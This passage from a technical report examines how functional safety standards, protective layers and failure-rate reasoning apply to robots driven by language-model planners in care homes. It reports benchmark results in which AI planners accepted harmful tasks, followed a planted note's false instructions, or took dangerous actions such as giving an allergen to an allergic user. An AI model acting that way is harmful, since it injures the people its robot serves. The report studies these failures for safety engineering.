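| The switch fails | 0.4 × 2.0×10⁻⁷ | 8.0×10⁻⁸ |
| Both contactors fail independently | (0.9 × 5.0×10⁻⁷)² × 8,760 | 0.2×10⁻⁸ |
| One cause disables both contactors | 0.1 × 5.0×10⁻⁷ | 5.0×10⁻⁸ |
| Total PFH | | 1.3×10⁻⁷ |

The result is near the better end of PL d. The second contactor cuts the contactors' contribution by a factor of ten. Almost all of what remains comes from shared causes, so a third contactor would barely help. Checking a planner with a second copy of itself would be limited in the same way, because both copies have had the same training and will tend to make the same mistakes.

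With a single contactor the total would be 5.8×10⁻⁷, which is still within the range for PL d, but IEC 62061 requires the second contactor anyway. Under ISO 13849-1, the single-contactor design would reach only PL c according to Lundteigen's table, because its average coverage is 73.6% and the table classes anything below 90% as low. (Her text calls the coverage medium and accepts the design for PL d, which looks like a slip.) Structural rules like these are a sensible precaution against poor failure data.

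The data on failure rates are often poor. In *Functional safety of machine controls*, a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers, Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues (2019) accept that engineers can only approximate the probability of failure. ISO's *Safety of machinery — Safety-related parts of control systems* (2026) gives a fuller method, but it assumes that failure rates stay constant, and users must verify this for their own system. The 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 includes a procedure for assigning a performance level and a PFH without data on time to failure. IEEE's *Safety of Machinery Does ISO 13849 1 2023 work for you* (2023) lists that procedure among the edition's technical flaws.

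If all 1,000 care-home robots had this stop and used it as often as the saw does, the fleet would have about 1.2 dangerous failures a year (1,000 × 8,760 × 1.3×10⁻⁷). The calculation uses 8,760 hours, rather than the 2,000 that each robot works, because the failure rates are averages over the calendar year. Each failure could let one dangerous plan through before the staff noticed. The target for the fleet is one hazardous event a year, so a stop that comfortably meets PL d might use up the entire allowance.

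### Industrial robots: default levels and contact limits

ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, has one part for the robot and one for the complete application, such as a robot with its gripper and fencing. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, ISO published new editions of both parts in February 2025, and the European Commission cited them in the EU's Official Journal on 7 September 2026, so they are now harmonised standards.

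The previous edition required PL d for almost all safety functions. The new edition sets a default for each function. A protective stop and the function that keeps a robot at a reduced speed of at most 250 mm per second both need PL d. An emergency stop needs only PL c, presumably because it backs up other measures and works only if somebody presses the button. Designers may depart from a default if they carry out a more comprehensive risk assessment.

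The 2025 edition also creates a class for very weak robots. *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025) lists three conditions for Class I: the moving parts weigh at most 10 kg, the tool moves at no more than 250 mm per second, and the arm can exert no more than 50 newtons. The robot must meet all three through its construction, without relying on a safety function. Safety functions on Class I robots need only PL b. All other industrial robots belong to Class II. The new edition adds an option for Class II, PL d with a PFH below 4.43×10⁻⁷, which permits a simpler design with one channel and automatic testing.

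Some applications allow a person and a robot to touch. The standard distinguishes clamping contact, in which a hand is trapped, from transient contact, in which the robot knocks an arm aside. It limits both force, which matters most for broad surfaces, and pressure, which matters most for edges. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) traces these limits to a 2016 specification with pain thresholds for 29 regions of the body. Limiting force is now a binding requirement for applications that rely on it for safety, but the table of thresholds is in an informative annex, which is not binding.

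DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* explains that the thresholds come largely from the University of Mainz, where researchers measured how much pressure from a small plunger starts to hurt at different points on the body. Ferraro and colleagues report that 50 newtons is below the pain threshold for every part of the body in the study. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) describes newer experiments that measure real impacts and separate the onset of pain from the most pain people will tolerate. These should give better limits than the older worst-case tables.

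A force limit, like the mixing valve for the bath, makes some planner errors harmless however often they occur, which a PFH does not. But the protection is narrow: a Class I robot, limited to 50 newtons (about the weight of 5 kg), cannot lift a resident out of bed but can still bring her the wrong pills.

ISO 10218 does not cover care homes. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) restricts it to workplaces closed to the public, where the people present are working adults. This matters because an old person's skin may tear under pressure that a factory worker would find only uncomfortable.

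### Service robots and robots that balance

ISO 13482 is the closest match for a care-home robot. The 2014 edition covers personal care robots, including mobile servants, robots that assist a person's movements and robots that carry people. It applies the same order of measures as ISO 12100. The second edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, extends the scope to professional and commercial service robots. It bases requirements on the conditions of contact between people and robots, and adds material on functional safety. ISO registered the final draft for approval in July 2025, and it was still in the approval phase in June 2026.

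A humanoid may fall over when its power is cut, possibly onto the person whose approach triggered the stop. Neither standard was designed around this problem. Cutting the power is the usual way to make a robot arm safe, and the saw calculation above counts it as a success. ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, is for robots that, like humanoids, need active control to stay upright.

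In June 2026 ISO 25785-1 was a committee draft, an early stage at which national bodies comment on the text. Novanta, a component supplier that takes part in the working group, writes in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would put publication around mid-2028. A parallel European version, which ISS's *prSRPS EN ISO 25785-1:2026* links to the EU's new machinery regulation, is under way. The draft applies only to industrial workplaces closed to the public, so a humanoid in a care home will still fall under ISO 13482. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, which would set common rules for industrial and service robots, was at an even earlier stage, a working draft.

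### What PFH leaves out

The saw calculation does not include software. Lundteigen omits the controller from the example, and including it would have added only its hardware failures to the total, because PFH covers only random hardware failures. Engineers address systematic failures, including software faults, by following rules for how they develop the system.

IEC 62061's software rules cover development steps, requirements, programming tools, modular design, coding, testing, documentation and change control. A team that follows the rules for a given level may use its software in a safety function of that level. The team assumes that following the rules has made the remaining faults rare enough to ignore, so it does not estimate how often the software will fail.

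These rules apply to software that carries out a safety function. If the planner only decides where to put the tray, and a separate scanner stops the arm, a manufacturer can satisfy ISO 13849-1 without determining how often the planner is wrong.

PFH therefore measures failures of a safety function rather than injuries, and the injury rate can be lower or higher. A stop can fail in an empty room and hurt nobody, and people can get hurt while every safety function works. Suppose the care-home planner makes one dangerous plan in 10,000, or 4,000 a year across the fleet, and 1% of them are scalding baths. A scanner that detects people near the arm doesn't measure water temperature, so residents face 40 scalding baths a year. The stop's hardware fails about 1.2 times a year, and replacing it with a PL e stop would reduce those failures but not the number of scalding baths.

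In *Rethinking robotic safety*, Sharif (2026) argues more broadly that safety practice assumes movements that engineers programmed in advance and a worst case they can write down, while AI behaviour is random. Sharif's company, 3Laws, works on robot safety and so has a commercial interest in this conclusion. The criticism applies less to a protective stop, which cuts the power whatever movement the planner chose, than to the earlier risk assessment, in which someone has to list the hazards before choosing safety functions. A designer who never thought of a kettle on a resident's lap will not specify a function to prevent it.

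### Does software have a failure rate?

Many engineers defend the absence of a number by arguing that software has no failure rate. They reason that a program does not wear out, that it always gives the same output for the same input, and that only things that fail at random have a rate. In their view, a faulty program fails every time on some inputs and never on the rest, so the right response is to find the fault.

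Software can have a failure rate even though it does not wear out as a contactor does. Road accidents also have a rate, though worn parts cause few of them.

A conventional program also gives identical outputs for identical inputs, provided that "input" includes stored data and the timing of signals. Somebody who knew the next input could therefore predict what the program would do, but in practice hardly anyone knows it. Bev Littlewood, a software reliability researcher at City University in London, and others built a theory on this point. Users supply inputs in an unpredictable order and some of those inputs trigger a fault, so failures also occur at unpredictable times, even if the program itself contains no randomness.

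Under a stated pattern of use, the probability that a program fails on the next request is

θ = Σ *Q*(*x*) × *F*(*x*),

where *Q*(*x*) is the probability that the next request is *x*, and *F*(*x*) is 1 if the program fails on *x* and 0 if it does not. Multiplying θ by the number of requests per hour gives a failure rate. Littlewood's view seems clearly right as a matter of definition. What survives of the opposing view is a practical warning: an engineer who knows neither *Q* nor *F* cannot calculate θ, and careful development is worth more than an invented number.

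The case for a failure rate is stronger when a language planner samples its outputs. Its plans for the same request vary, so *F*(*x*) is a probability between 0 and 1 instead of exactly 0 or 1. The planner would therefore have a failure rate even if every request were identical, whereas a conventional program would either always fail or never fail.

The planner still has a failure rate if sampling is switched off and it always picks the most probable word. Each *F*(*x*) moves close to 0 or 1, as in a conventional program, but failures still occur because requests vary. The overall rate may rise or fall, since a request that led to scalding water once in 100 tries might never do so again, while one that did so 60 times in 100 might do so every time.

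The dangerous failure rate depends on both the planner and how people use it. Suppose one plan in 50 in the care-home fleet is for a bath, which makes 800,000 baths a year. Residents ask for 99% of these in ordinary words, and the planner makes one in 100,000 of them dangerously hot. For the other 1%, residents ask for the water "toasty", and the planner makes one in 100 dangerously hot. Each year, about 8 ordinary requests and 80 "toasty" requests would then lead to scalding baths. If a cold year raised the share of "toasty" requests to 10%, the total would rise from 88 to about 807 without any change to the planner.

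A hazard rate is therefore close to meaningless without a description of the requests behind it. An update to the model changes *F*, and moving the robot to another care home changes *Q*. The formula is no use when a visitor deliberately tries to trick the robot, because he picks the worst request he can find. A contactor's failure rate also depends on use, but the designer needs to know only the number of operations a year. For a planner, the description of use has to include everything that residents might say and everything the cameras might capture.

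The existing development rules do not fill this gap well. Reviewers can check ordinary code against a specification line by line, but they cannot check a planner this way because no line in it sets, for example, the temperature of a bath. Testing and change control still make sense for a planner, but the rules on modular design and coding apply mainly to the software around it. If a manufacturer wants the planner to carry out a safety function, a planner that rewrites its own notes also fits badly with the requirement that only authorised people may modify safety software.

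### Standards for machine learning

ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), considers three arrangements: AI that carries out a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI used to design safety functions. A care-home robot with a separate scanner is an example of the second. If the manufacturer instead relied on the planning model to stop the robot when a person came near, the AI would be carrying out the safety function, and the manufacturer would need far stronger evidence about the model.

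TR 5469 also sorts AI technology by how well engineers can assess it. Some simple models fit the existing functional safety standards, others need additional methods that engineers can put together, and a third group has no known set of adequate methods. A planner based on a large language model would probably fall in the third group at present if used for a safety function, which is a reason to keep it out of the protective layer. TR 5469 is a technical report, so it imposes no requirements.

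Its successor, TS 22440, is meant to contain requirements. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the first part covers the same three arrangements and is for use alongside the existing functional safety standards. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes a second part with guidance. The third part consists of examples, and national bodies had until 11 April 2026 to comment on the committee draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. The scope refers to risk factors, processes, methods and architectures, which suggests that TS 22440 will add rules on development and design rather than set a tolerable error rate for a planner.

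ISO 21448, a 2022 standard for road vehicles, comes closer to covering the scalding bath. It deals with harm that occurs when nothing has broken and the software works as designed. For example, a camera system that is poor at telling white lorries from the sky may mistake one for the other when the sun is low behind the lorry. The standard calls the system's weakness a functional insufficiency and the circumstances that expose it, here the low sun, a triggering condition. In the care home, the insufficiency would be the planner's limited ability to predict what hot water does to old skin, and the triggering condition would be the word "toasty".

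The method sorts situations by whether they are safe and whether the developers know about them. Developers reduce the known unsafe situations by redesign or by restricting use, and search for unknown ones through analysis, simulation and road tests. They also set a criterion for the risk that may remain, and the standard mentions ALARP, minimum endogenous mortality, GAMAB and positive risk balance as possible bases for it. A planner's hazard rate would fit into this scheme much better than into a PFH calculation. But ISO 21448 leaves the choice of criterion to the developer. It also covers only road vehicles, so its use by a robot manufacturer would be voluntary.

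## Safety functions: can protection be kept separate from the planner?

No robot standard in force sets a tolerable error rate for a planner. A safety engineer can argue that none is needed if an independent protective layer limits how fast the robot moves, how hard it pushes and where it goes. People nearby would then stay safe even when the planner's output is nonsense, so nobody would have to certify how often the planner is wrong.

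The general standard IEC 61508 supports much of this reply. Omron's *Do Control Systems That Place Demands On A Safety-Related System Have To …* summarises when an ordinary control system can stay outside the safety-related part of a machine. The designer must assume that the control system has a dangerous failure rate above 10⁻⁵ per hour, show that its actual rate is no higher than the assumed one, identify all its reasonably foreseeable dangerous failure modes, and keep it separate from the safety system.

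If one in 10,000 of a care-home planner's plans is dangerous, it produces 2×10⁻³ dangerous plans per hour. That is 200 times 10⁻⁵, so the standard allows a very poor planner. The standard still requires evidence for the planner's rate, but ten robots would produce about 40 dangerous plans in a year, enough for a rough estimate. Identifying every foreseeable way the planner could be dangerous is much harder.

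Separation is attractive because it caps the hazard rate. The chip company Analog Devices points out that hazardous events cannot occur more often than undetected dangerous failures of the safety function. If a robot's stop fails unnoticed once in 100 years, even a planner that makes a dangerous plan every day would cause only about one hazardous event a century, provided that staff repair the stop after the first event.

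The argument needs four premises:

1. Every serious hazard shows up in a quantity that the layer measures.
2. Whatever the robot is doing, the layer can bring it to a safe state.
3. The layer is independent, so the conditions that make the planner fail do not also make the layer fail.
4. The layer acts before the robot hurts anyone.

If all four premises are true, the hazard rate depends only on the layer's reliability. The reasoning is sound, and the dispute is over whether the premises hold for a given robot and task.

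### How a protective layer intervenes

In lecture slides on humanoid robots, Hoffmann (2022) lists what a robot's safety functions can monitor, including speed, workspace, collisions, force, load and direction of movement. Speed and separation monitoring combines two of these quantities to keep the robot far enough from people to stop in time. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics*, use the condition

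*d* ≥ *v* × *T* + *d*₀,

where *d* is the distance between person and robot, *v* is the highest speed at which they can approach each other, *T* is the time from camera image to stop signal, and *d*₀ is 1.5 times the robot's braking distance. The robot stops if anyone comes closer than the minimum distance, slows down if someone is in a wider zone around it, and otherwise runs at full speed.

That margin looks too small for a person who keeps walking. Suppose an arm moving at 1 m/s takes 0.4 seconds and 0.2 m to stop, while a nurse walks towards it at 1.6 m/s. With a response time of 58 milliseconds, the condition requires 2.6 × 0.058 + 0.3 = 0.45 m. But the nurse covers 0.64 m while the arm brakes, so she would run into it when it was still moving at about 0.7 m/s. A safe distance would be about 1 m.

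A safety filter corrects individual movements instead of stopping the robot. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) describes the usual arrangement for a vision-language-action model. An engineer defines a function *h* of the robot's state, such as the distance between the robot's body and the nearest obstacle, and the robot counts as safe while *h* is not negative. At every time step, the filter replaces the model's proposed action with the closest one that keeps the robot safe. Many filters do this with control barrier functions, which *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes as computationally fast and minimally invasive. In their simplest form, they limit how quickly *h* may shrink:

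d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α × *h*.

If α is 2 per second, a gripper may approach a resident's face at up to 1 m/s when it is 50 cm away, but only 0.1 m/s when it is 5 cm away.

Reachability filters work further ahead, computing every state a robot could reach if it carried out a plan, allowing for uncertainty. They reject the plan if any of those states is unsafe. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) describes one system that discards a language model's unsafe actions this way in real time and another that does so for driving. The more uncertainty a filter allows for, the more harmless plans it rejects.

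Rule checks examine the written plan. Huang and colleagues describe two examples. SafeGate derives constraints from ISO 13482 and uses a logic solver to block dangerous commands. Safety Chip translates safety instructions into temporal logic, a notation for the order in which things must happen. A rule could forbid the robot to help a resident into the bath until a thermometer had shown a safe temperature, whereas speed and force limits cannot prevent scalding. But rule checks work only if the planner writes out its steps. Huang and colleagues also note that people often still have to review and correct the rules that a language model produces.

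Rule checks also block some safe plans. If a check rejected one safe plan in 100, it would block 400,000 safe plans a year across the care-home fleet, about 100 for every dangerous plan, and staff would soon look for a way to switch it off.

Some developers have a second language model review the plan. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* says this division of roles reduces correlated errors. It probably does, provided the second model has different training or better information.

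### A prototype with two channels

Huang and colleagues built a protective stop from two inexpensive computer boards, each of which processes camera images and produces its own safety signal. They aimed for PL d with a Category 3 structure, in which no single fault disables the safety function. Each board has its own power supply and a timer that triggers a safe state if the software hangs. The boards exchange regular signals and monitor each other's voltages. A language model helped turn ISO 13849-1 into a distance condition during design, but it plays no part in stopping the robot.

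The researchers timed 10,000 cycles in scenes with one worker, a partly hidden worker and several workers. The average response took 35 to 40 milliseconds, depending on the scene, and the slowest took 53 to 58. They treat the slowest response as the worst case, but 10,000 cycles take about six minutes, and a longer run could include a slower response.

They also caused faults on purpose. The system detected a hung processor in 2 milliseconds, a power drop in 38 and a lost signal between the boards in 52. It took 2 seconds to detect a sensor fault, because the designers had set a long threshold to avoid false alarms. Some faults required a restart of about 40 seconds, during which the other board kept working.

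This design should cope well with a fault in one board. But two boards with the same detector would probably overlook the same person, such as a resident lying on the floor under a blanket, and in that case the second board helps much less. Huang and colleagues report neither a PFH nor how often the detector misses people, and they do not claim certification. The prototype is good evidence that cheap hardware can react quickly, but it provides little evidence on whether it would react to every resident.

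### Four robots

The premises fit some robots much better than others.

| Robot | Does the layer measure the hazard? | Is there a safe state? | Is the layer independent? | Does it act in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fenced arm | Yes | Yes, with the power off | Yes | Yes, if the fence is far enough away |
| Legged robot | Yes, if it detects people reliably | Only once the robot is sitting | Partly | Only if it detects people early |
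| Robot carrying hot soup | Only with a temperature sensor | Not always | Only if the sensor bypasses the planner | Only at low speed |
| Robot handing over medicine | Not through speed, force or position | Not always | Yes, with a separate barcode reader | Yes |

A fenced robot arm has a switch that detects whether the gate is open and has no connection to the planner. Cutting the power makes the brakes hold the arm, and the fence is far enough away to give the arm time to stop before anyone reaches it. Half the planner's output could be dangerous without anyone getting hurt. The arm might still throw a part over the fence, but a taller fence would prevent that.

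In *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, Prather and Keller (2025) report that current humanoids weigh 66 kg on average and warn that a catastrophic failure could make one fall on a toddler or an elderly person. Nathan Bivans, chief technology officer of the safety supplier FORT Robotics, writes in Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* that when a safety stop makes a legged robot fall, the fall may be more dangerous than the hazard that led to the stop. The mechanics of his argument are hard to dispute, though his company would benefit from a move away from simple stops.

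A legged robot has to sit or kneel before it can safely lose power, and it needs working motors, a battery and balance software to do so. The protective layer therefore depends on parts of the machine that it is supposed to override. If sitting down takes two seconds, a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 3.2 m before the robot is down. POSITRON's *Safety for Humanoid Robots*, a supplier's white paper, adds the area swept by a falling humanoid to the separation distance. For a robot 1.8 m tall, that would add nearly 2 m, so it could not hand anything to anyone while standing.

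Agility Robotics, the US maker of the Digit humanoid, ran into these problems in practice. Its *Built for the Real World* describes how the company first relied on a remote emergency stop and then added an external safety controller. The robot fell over if it lost communication with that controller, which created a new hazard. Agility then put a safety controller on board to intervene if the main software had a bug or made a bad decision. It also added a Category 1 stop, which keeps the motors powered until the robot has come to a controlled halt. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that the controller's safety functions met PL d. Agility still decided this was not enough to protect people nearby and kept its robots behind physical barriers.

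Agility unveiled Digit 5 in September 2026 and intends it to work without those barriers. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026) reports that an independent safety system on the robot can intervene without a cloud connection, while separate software coordinates the fleet. The robot should avoid a person, stop or sit down, depending on the situation. Koetsier's *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (2026) reports that FORT Robotics provides a hand-held stop and systems that extend detection beyond the robot's own sensors. Digit 5 weighs 129 kg, almost twice as much as the average humanoid, which makes a fall more serious.

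Digit 5 detects people using AI that runs on an NVIDIA computer. NVIDIA says this computer has a safety processor with its own power and clocks, physically isolated from the main processors. For systems with external cameras, NVIDIA also provides a monitor that detects blocked lenses and unfamiliar conditions, such as dimmed lights, and triggers a return to a safe state. These precautions are sensible, but the protective layer now contains a learned model with its own error rate. Agility lists measurable performance of safety AI among its principles. Separation still helps because detecting a person is a much narrower task than planning a day's care, so its error rate should be easier to establish.

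Barrier-free operation was still a development objective in November 2026, with early access for customers planned for the first half of 2027. Agility aims for "cooperative safety", in which a person and a robot share a space at a safe distance. According to Tech Briefs, a company executive distinguishes this from collaborative safety, in which a person and a robot can touch the same object at the same time. Handing someone a cup of pills requires collaborative safety, so Digit 5 will not be ready for a care home even if Agility achieves barrier-free operation.

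*ARGOS* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to find hazards that arise from combinations of circumstances. In one case, a robot is delivering hot soup when a child playing nearby runs towards it. The robot makes an emergency stop, and the soup sloshes out and scalds the child. The protective stop causes the injury even though every component works. The system generates a requirement that limits how hard the robot may brake while carrying something hot.

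Gentle braking needs more room than hard braking. Suppose the robot moves at 1 m/s and the child runs towards it at 2 m/s. Ignoring reaction time, braking at 5 m/s² takes 0.2 seconds, during which the robot covers 0.1 m and the child 0.4 m. Braking at 1 m/s² takes 1 second, and the robot covers 0.5 m and the child 2 m. If the child comes through a door 1.5 m away, hard braking may spill the soup, but gentle braking leads to a collision. At 0.3 m/s, the robot would need only about 0.65 m between them to brake gently, so it could stop in time. A lid on the bowl would help even more, because hard braking would be less likely to spill the soup.

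The layer also has to detect that the load is hot. If it relies on the planner for this, it is no longer independent, because a planner that misclassifies hot soup as cold milk will disable the gentle braking. A temperature sensor in the tray avoids this dependence.

Chen and colleagues expanded 48 starting scenarios into 365 hazard scenarios, and they argue that open-ended instructions make a complete list impossible. This is a serious problem for a designer who lists tasks one by one. Grouping hazards by physical cause reduces the problem, because one temperature limit can cover soup, tea and bathwater, but the designer still has to identify temperature as a cause of harm.

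A robot can give a resident her neighbour's tablets at a safe speed, with a gentle grip and from a proper distance. Monitoring the quantities on Hoffmann's list would not reveal the mistake.

A camera might detect the wrong pill, but the published results for this kind of recognition are weak. Huang and colleagues also tested how well models spot abnormal objects and abnormal behaviour in video. Their measure was AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random abnormal example above a random normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The average was 0.75 for behaviour and 0.68 for objects, with 0.45 on one of the three object datasets. The object tests used video of industrial processes, so they are only indirect evidence about pills. A leading general-purpose model would probably read a medicine label much better, but the protective layer would then be prone to the same kind of error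 as the planner.

A barcode reader is a better solution. If a cabinet opens only when the code on the resident's wristband matches the prescription, the robot never gets the wrong tablets. This turns a hazard that the layer could not measure into one that it can. Stopping isn't always safe, though, because a resident may need her insulin, so the system has to call a nurse when the codes do not match. In this case there is usually time for the nurse to come.

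### One miss in 4,000

With one dangerous plan in 10,000 and 20 plans an hour, each care-home robot makes 2×10⁻³ dangerous plans per hour. The target is 5×10⁻⁷ hazardous events per hour. If every dangerous plan that gets past the layer reaches a person, the layer may miss a share of only

5×10⁻⁷ ÷ (2×10⁻³) = 2.5×10⁻⁴,

or one in 4,000.

In safety engineering, a demand is an event to which a safety function must respond. At 2,000 hours a year, dangerous plans alone produce four demands per robot-year. Under IEC 61508, as cited by Intertek (2026), a function that acts only on demand is in high-demand mode if demands come more than once a year. Four a year is above that boundary, and at that rate a demand will probably arrive before a yearly inspection finds a failed stop.

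Engineers assess a low-demand function by multiplying the demand rate by the average probability that it is out of order. The circular-saw stop described earlier fails dangerously about 0.0012 times a year. With one inspection a year, a failure goes unnoticed for six months on average, so the stop is out of order about 0.06% of the time. At four demands a year, this gives roughly 0.0023 hazardous events a year, twice the rate at which the stop fails. That result is wrong if staff repair the stop after the first event, because it counts the same broken stop more than once. For high-demand functions, engineers therefore use the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour (PFH).

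At four demands a year, about three in four failures would be followed by a dangerous plan before the next yearly inspection. The fleet's 1.2 failures a year would then cause about 0.9 hazardous events a year, leaving only a tenth of the allowance for all other causes combined.

Another cause is dangerous plans that the layer was never built to recognise. PFH does not include them because it counts only random hardware failures. NTNU, the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, interprets a demand as a predefined state or event that requires a response. In this sense, a full kettle on a resident's lap places no demand on the layer if nobody predefined that situation.

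Suppose that 5% of dangerous plans are of a kind that the layer cannot recognise. The hazard rate from these plans alone is

0.05 × 2×10⁻³ = 10⁻⁴ per robot-hour,

which is 200 times the target. The fleet would have 200 hazardous events and two deaths a year, even if the layer caught every other dangerous plan. The 5% is invented, but even 1% would give 40 times the target. To meet the target with a 5% share, the planner would have to make no more than one dangerous plan in 2 million, so the manufacturer would need evidence about the planner after all.

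Independence matters just as much for hazards that the layer can recognise. Suppose a detector misses one person in 10,000 in good light and one in 100 in dim light, and the robot spends 1% of its time in dim corridors. Averaged over working time, the detector misses about one person in 5,000, which looks good enough. But if poor light also confuses the planner, so that half of all dangerous plans arise in those corridors, the detector misses a person in about one dangerous plan in 200, which is 20 times too often. Testing the planner and the detector separately would not reveal this problem.

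The safety filter can also make the planner perform worse. *Intervention-Robust VLA* describes how a filter's corrections can push a vision-language-action model away from the behaviour in its training examples. For example, a robot that swerves around a wheelchair may then reach for a cup from an angle its training didn't cover. Manufacturers should therefore measure the planner's error rate with the filter switched on. The paper proposes training the model on more varied demonstrations to reduce the problem.

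### Restricting the robot's tasks

Defenders of separation can answer most of these objections by restricting the robot until their assumptions hold. The care-home robot could have wheels instead of legs, carry hot food only in covered bowls and at 0.3 m/s, take medicine only from the barcode cabinet, and fill baths only through a mixing valve. Each restriction removes a hazard or turns it into something the safety layer can measure. This is probably the right approach for factory work today, because a manufacturer can control who enters the building and what the robot picks up.

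Keeping protection separate from the planner makes the robot less useful, however. At 0.3 m/s, a trip along a 30 m corridor takes 100 seconds, compared with 30 seconds at 1 m/s. Fences take up floor space. In Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, objects to surrounding each of 150 warehouse robots with 10-by-20 plexiglass walls. If he means feet, the enclosures would cover 30,000 square feet, or about 2,800 m². Diez was promoting a robot that works without walls, but his point about space is fair.

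In a care home, the most valuable tasks may also be the hardest to protect. Suppose bathing, lifting and medicine make up 10% of the fleet's plans but 95% of the dangerous plans that the layer cannot recognise. Dropping these tasks would cut the fleet's hazardous events from 200 a year to 10, which is still ten times the target. Carers would also have to do the lifting themselves, which injures their backs.

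A manufacturer could go further and replace free instructions with a menu of 40 tasks that engineers have checked. Conventional hazard analysis would work much better on a finite list of tasks. But the robot would lose the ability to attempt jobs that nobody had programmed, which was the reason for giving it a language planner.

Restrictions are also hard to change. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) notes that redefining the unsafe states usually means redesigning or retraining the filter, and investigates a learned filter that accepts constraints in ordinary language. Such a filter would be easier to adapt to a new care home, but it could also misinterpret a constraint.

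Bivans proposes a protective layer that responds to the situation by slowing or rerouting the robot before resorting to a stop. He argues that current layers assume the worst case and so restrict much safe work. NVIDIA gives an example from warehouses, where automated forklifts slow to a crawl inside trailers because their sensors mistake the walls and cargo for obstacles. Its solution uses external cameras to check that nobody is in the loading area, then temporarily mutes the forklift's onboard protection. This lets the forklift work faster, but during muting, a worker whom the cameras miss loses onboard protection that didn't depend on them.

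A manufacturer therefore does not need a certified rate for the planner on tasks where the layer covers every serious hazard. For the remaining tasks in the care home, the manufacturer would have to show that at most one in 40 million of the planner's plans is dangerous in a way the layer cannot recognise.

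## Certification evidence: how a low hazard rate could be shown

One dangerous plan in 40 million is a very demanding target. The best models of 2026 still produce dangerous plans in roughly one out of ten runs of tests designed to provoke them. The actual gap is smaller than the difference between these figures, because a robot in a care home rarely faces situations as hazardous as those in the tests.

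### Tests of dangerous plans

In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) tested four chatbots available in December 2023. They told each model that it controlled a robot with arms and asked it to rate a list of tasks, 31 of them harmful, as acceptable or unacceptable. HuggingChat, which ran Meta's Llama 2, accepted ten of the 31. ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 accepted eight, Google's Gemini accepted three and Microsoft's Copilot accepted one. All four accepted taking a mobility aid away from its user without permission. The wording of a task also affected the ratings. Every model rejected "sexual predation" by name, but two accepted photographing a shower room every 15 minutes.

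The study appeared in a journal in 2025, and The Robot Report's *Popular AI models aren't ready to safely run robots, say CMU researchers* (2025) describes its call for independent safety certification like that in aviation or medicine. Its results are now dated because the models are three years old. The tests were also limited, since each model answered the acceptability question once per task and no robot moved. Azeem and colleagues counted a model as unsafe if it accepted one harmful task, but did not count it as safe if it accepted none. They are right that a clean record does not establish safety. But failing a model for one harmful acceptance fits poorly with tolerable risk, because a planner that samples its outputs will produce a dangerous plan sooner or later, and what matters is how often it does so.

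In *LEASH*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let current models control robot arms. Their benchmark, RoboRisk, has 92 tasks in simulation and 13 on a physical arm. In some tasks the request itself is harmful, for example to put a phone into water. In others the danger comes from the route the arm takes, a cat that jumps into the laundry basket, a planted note with false instructions, or something the user said earlier. A run counts as harmful if the arm causes harm or comes close to it, for example by carrying a knife over someone's hand. The researchers judged the outcomes manually.

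The researchers ran each simulated task three times and each physical task once, with and without a protective system called LEASH. LEASH uses a fast decision model to review the request, every action and some irreversible steps, such as opening the gripper.

| Model | Harmful runs in simulation | With LEASH | Harmful runs on the physical arm | With LEASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% | 5.8% | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
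| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% | 0% | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% | 1.4% | 5 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2% | 12.7% | not tested | not tested |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | not tested | not tested | 3 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Grok 4.7 | not tested | not tested | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

Several failures could easily happen in a care home. Claude Opus 5.5 put a pear on the plate of a user who had just mentioned a pear allergy, and Gemini 4 Argon put several pills into a cup for a user who could take only one. The models did worst when a harmless request needed a careful route, as when GPT-6 Astra carried a cup of milk over a power strip. A separate robot-control service, the Dream API, caused no harm in 39 simulated runs but safely completed only 28% of them. A robot can avoid causing harm by doing very little, so a harm rate means little without a success rate.

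The zero harm counts on the physical arm are weaker evidence than they look. If LEASH had no effect on GPT-6 Astra and the model's true harm rate were 2 in 13, it would still complete 13 runs without harm about 11% of the time. Luck is a much less likely explanation for GPT-6.1 Sol, which caused harm in 5 of 13 runs without LEASH.

Google DeepMind has a series of safety benchmarks called ASIMOV. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0 and found that models handled danger worse in images and video than in text, had trouble staying within a particular robot's physical limits, and were less accurate when they were small or had little time to compute. Its successor, ASIMOV-Agentic, came out in July 2026. According to Google DeepMind's *Evals*, it tests whether a planning model refuses tasks that break operating limits, triggers a protective stop when a person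 comes too close or hardware fails, withholds tasks the movement model is unlikely to complete, and asks a human when an instruction is unclear.

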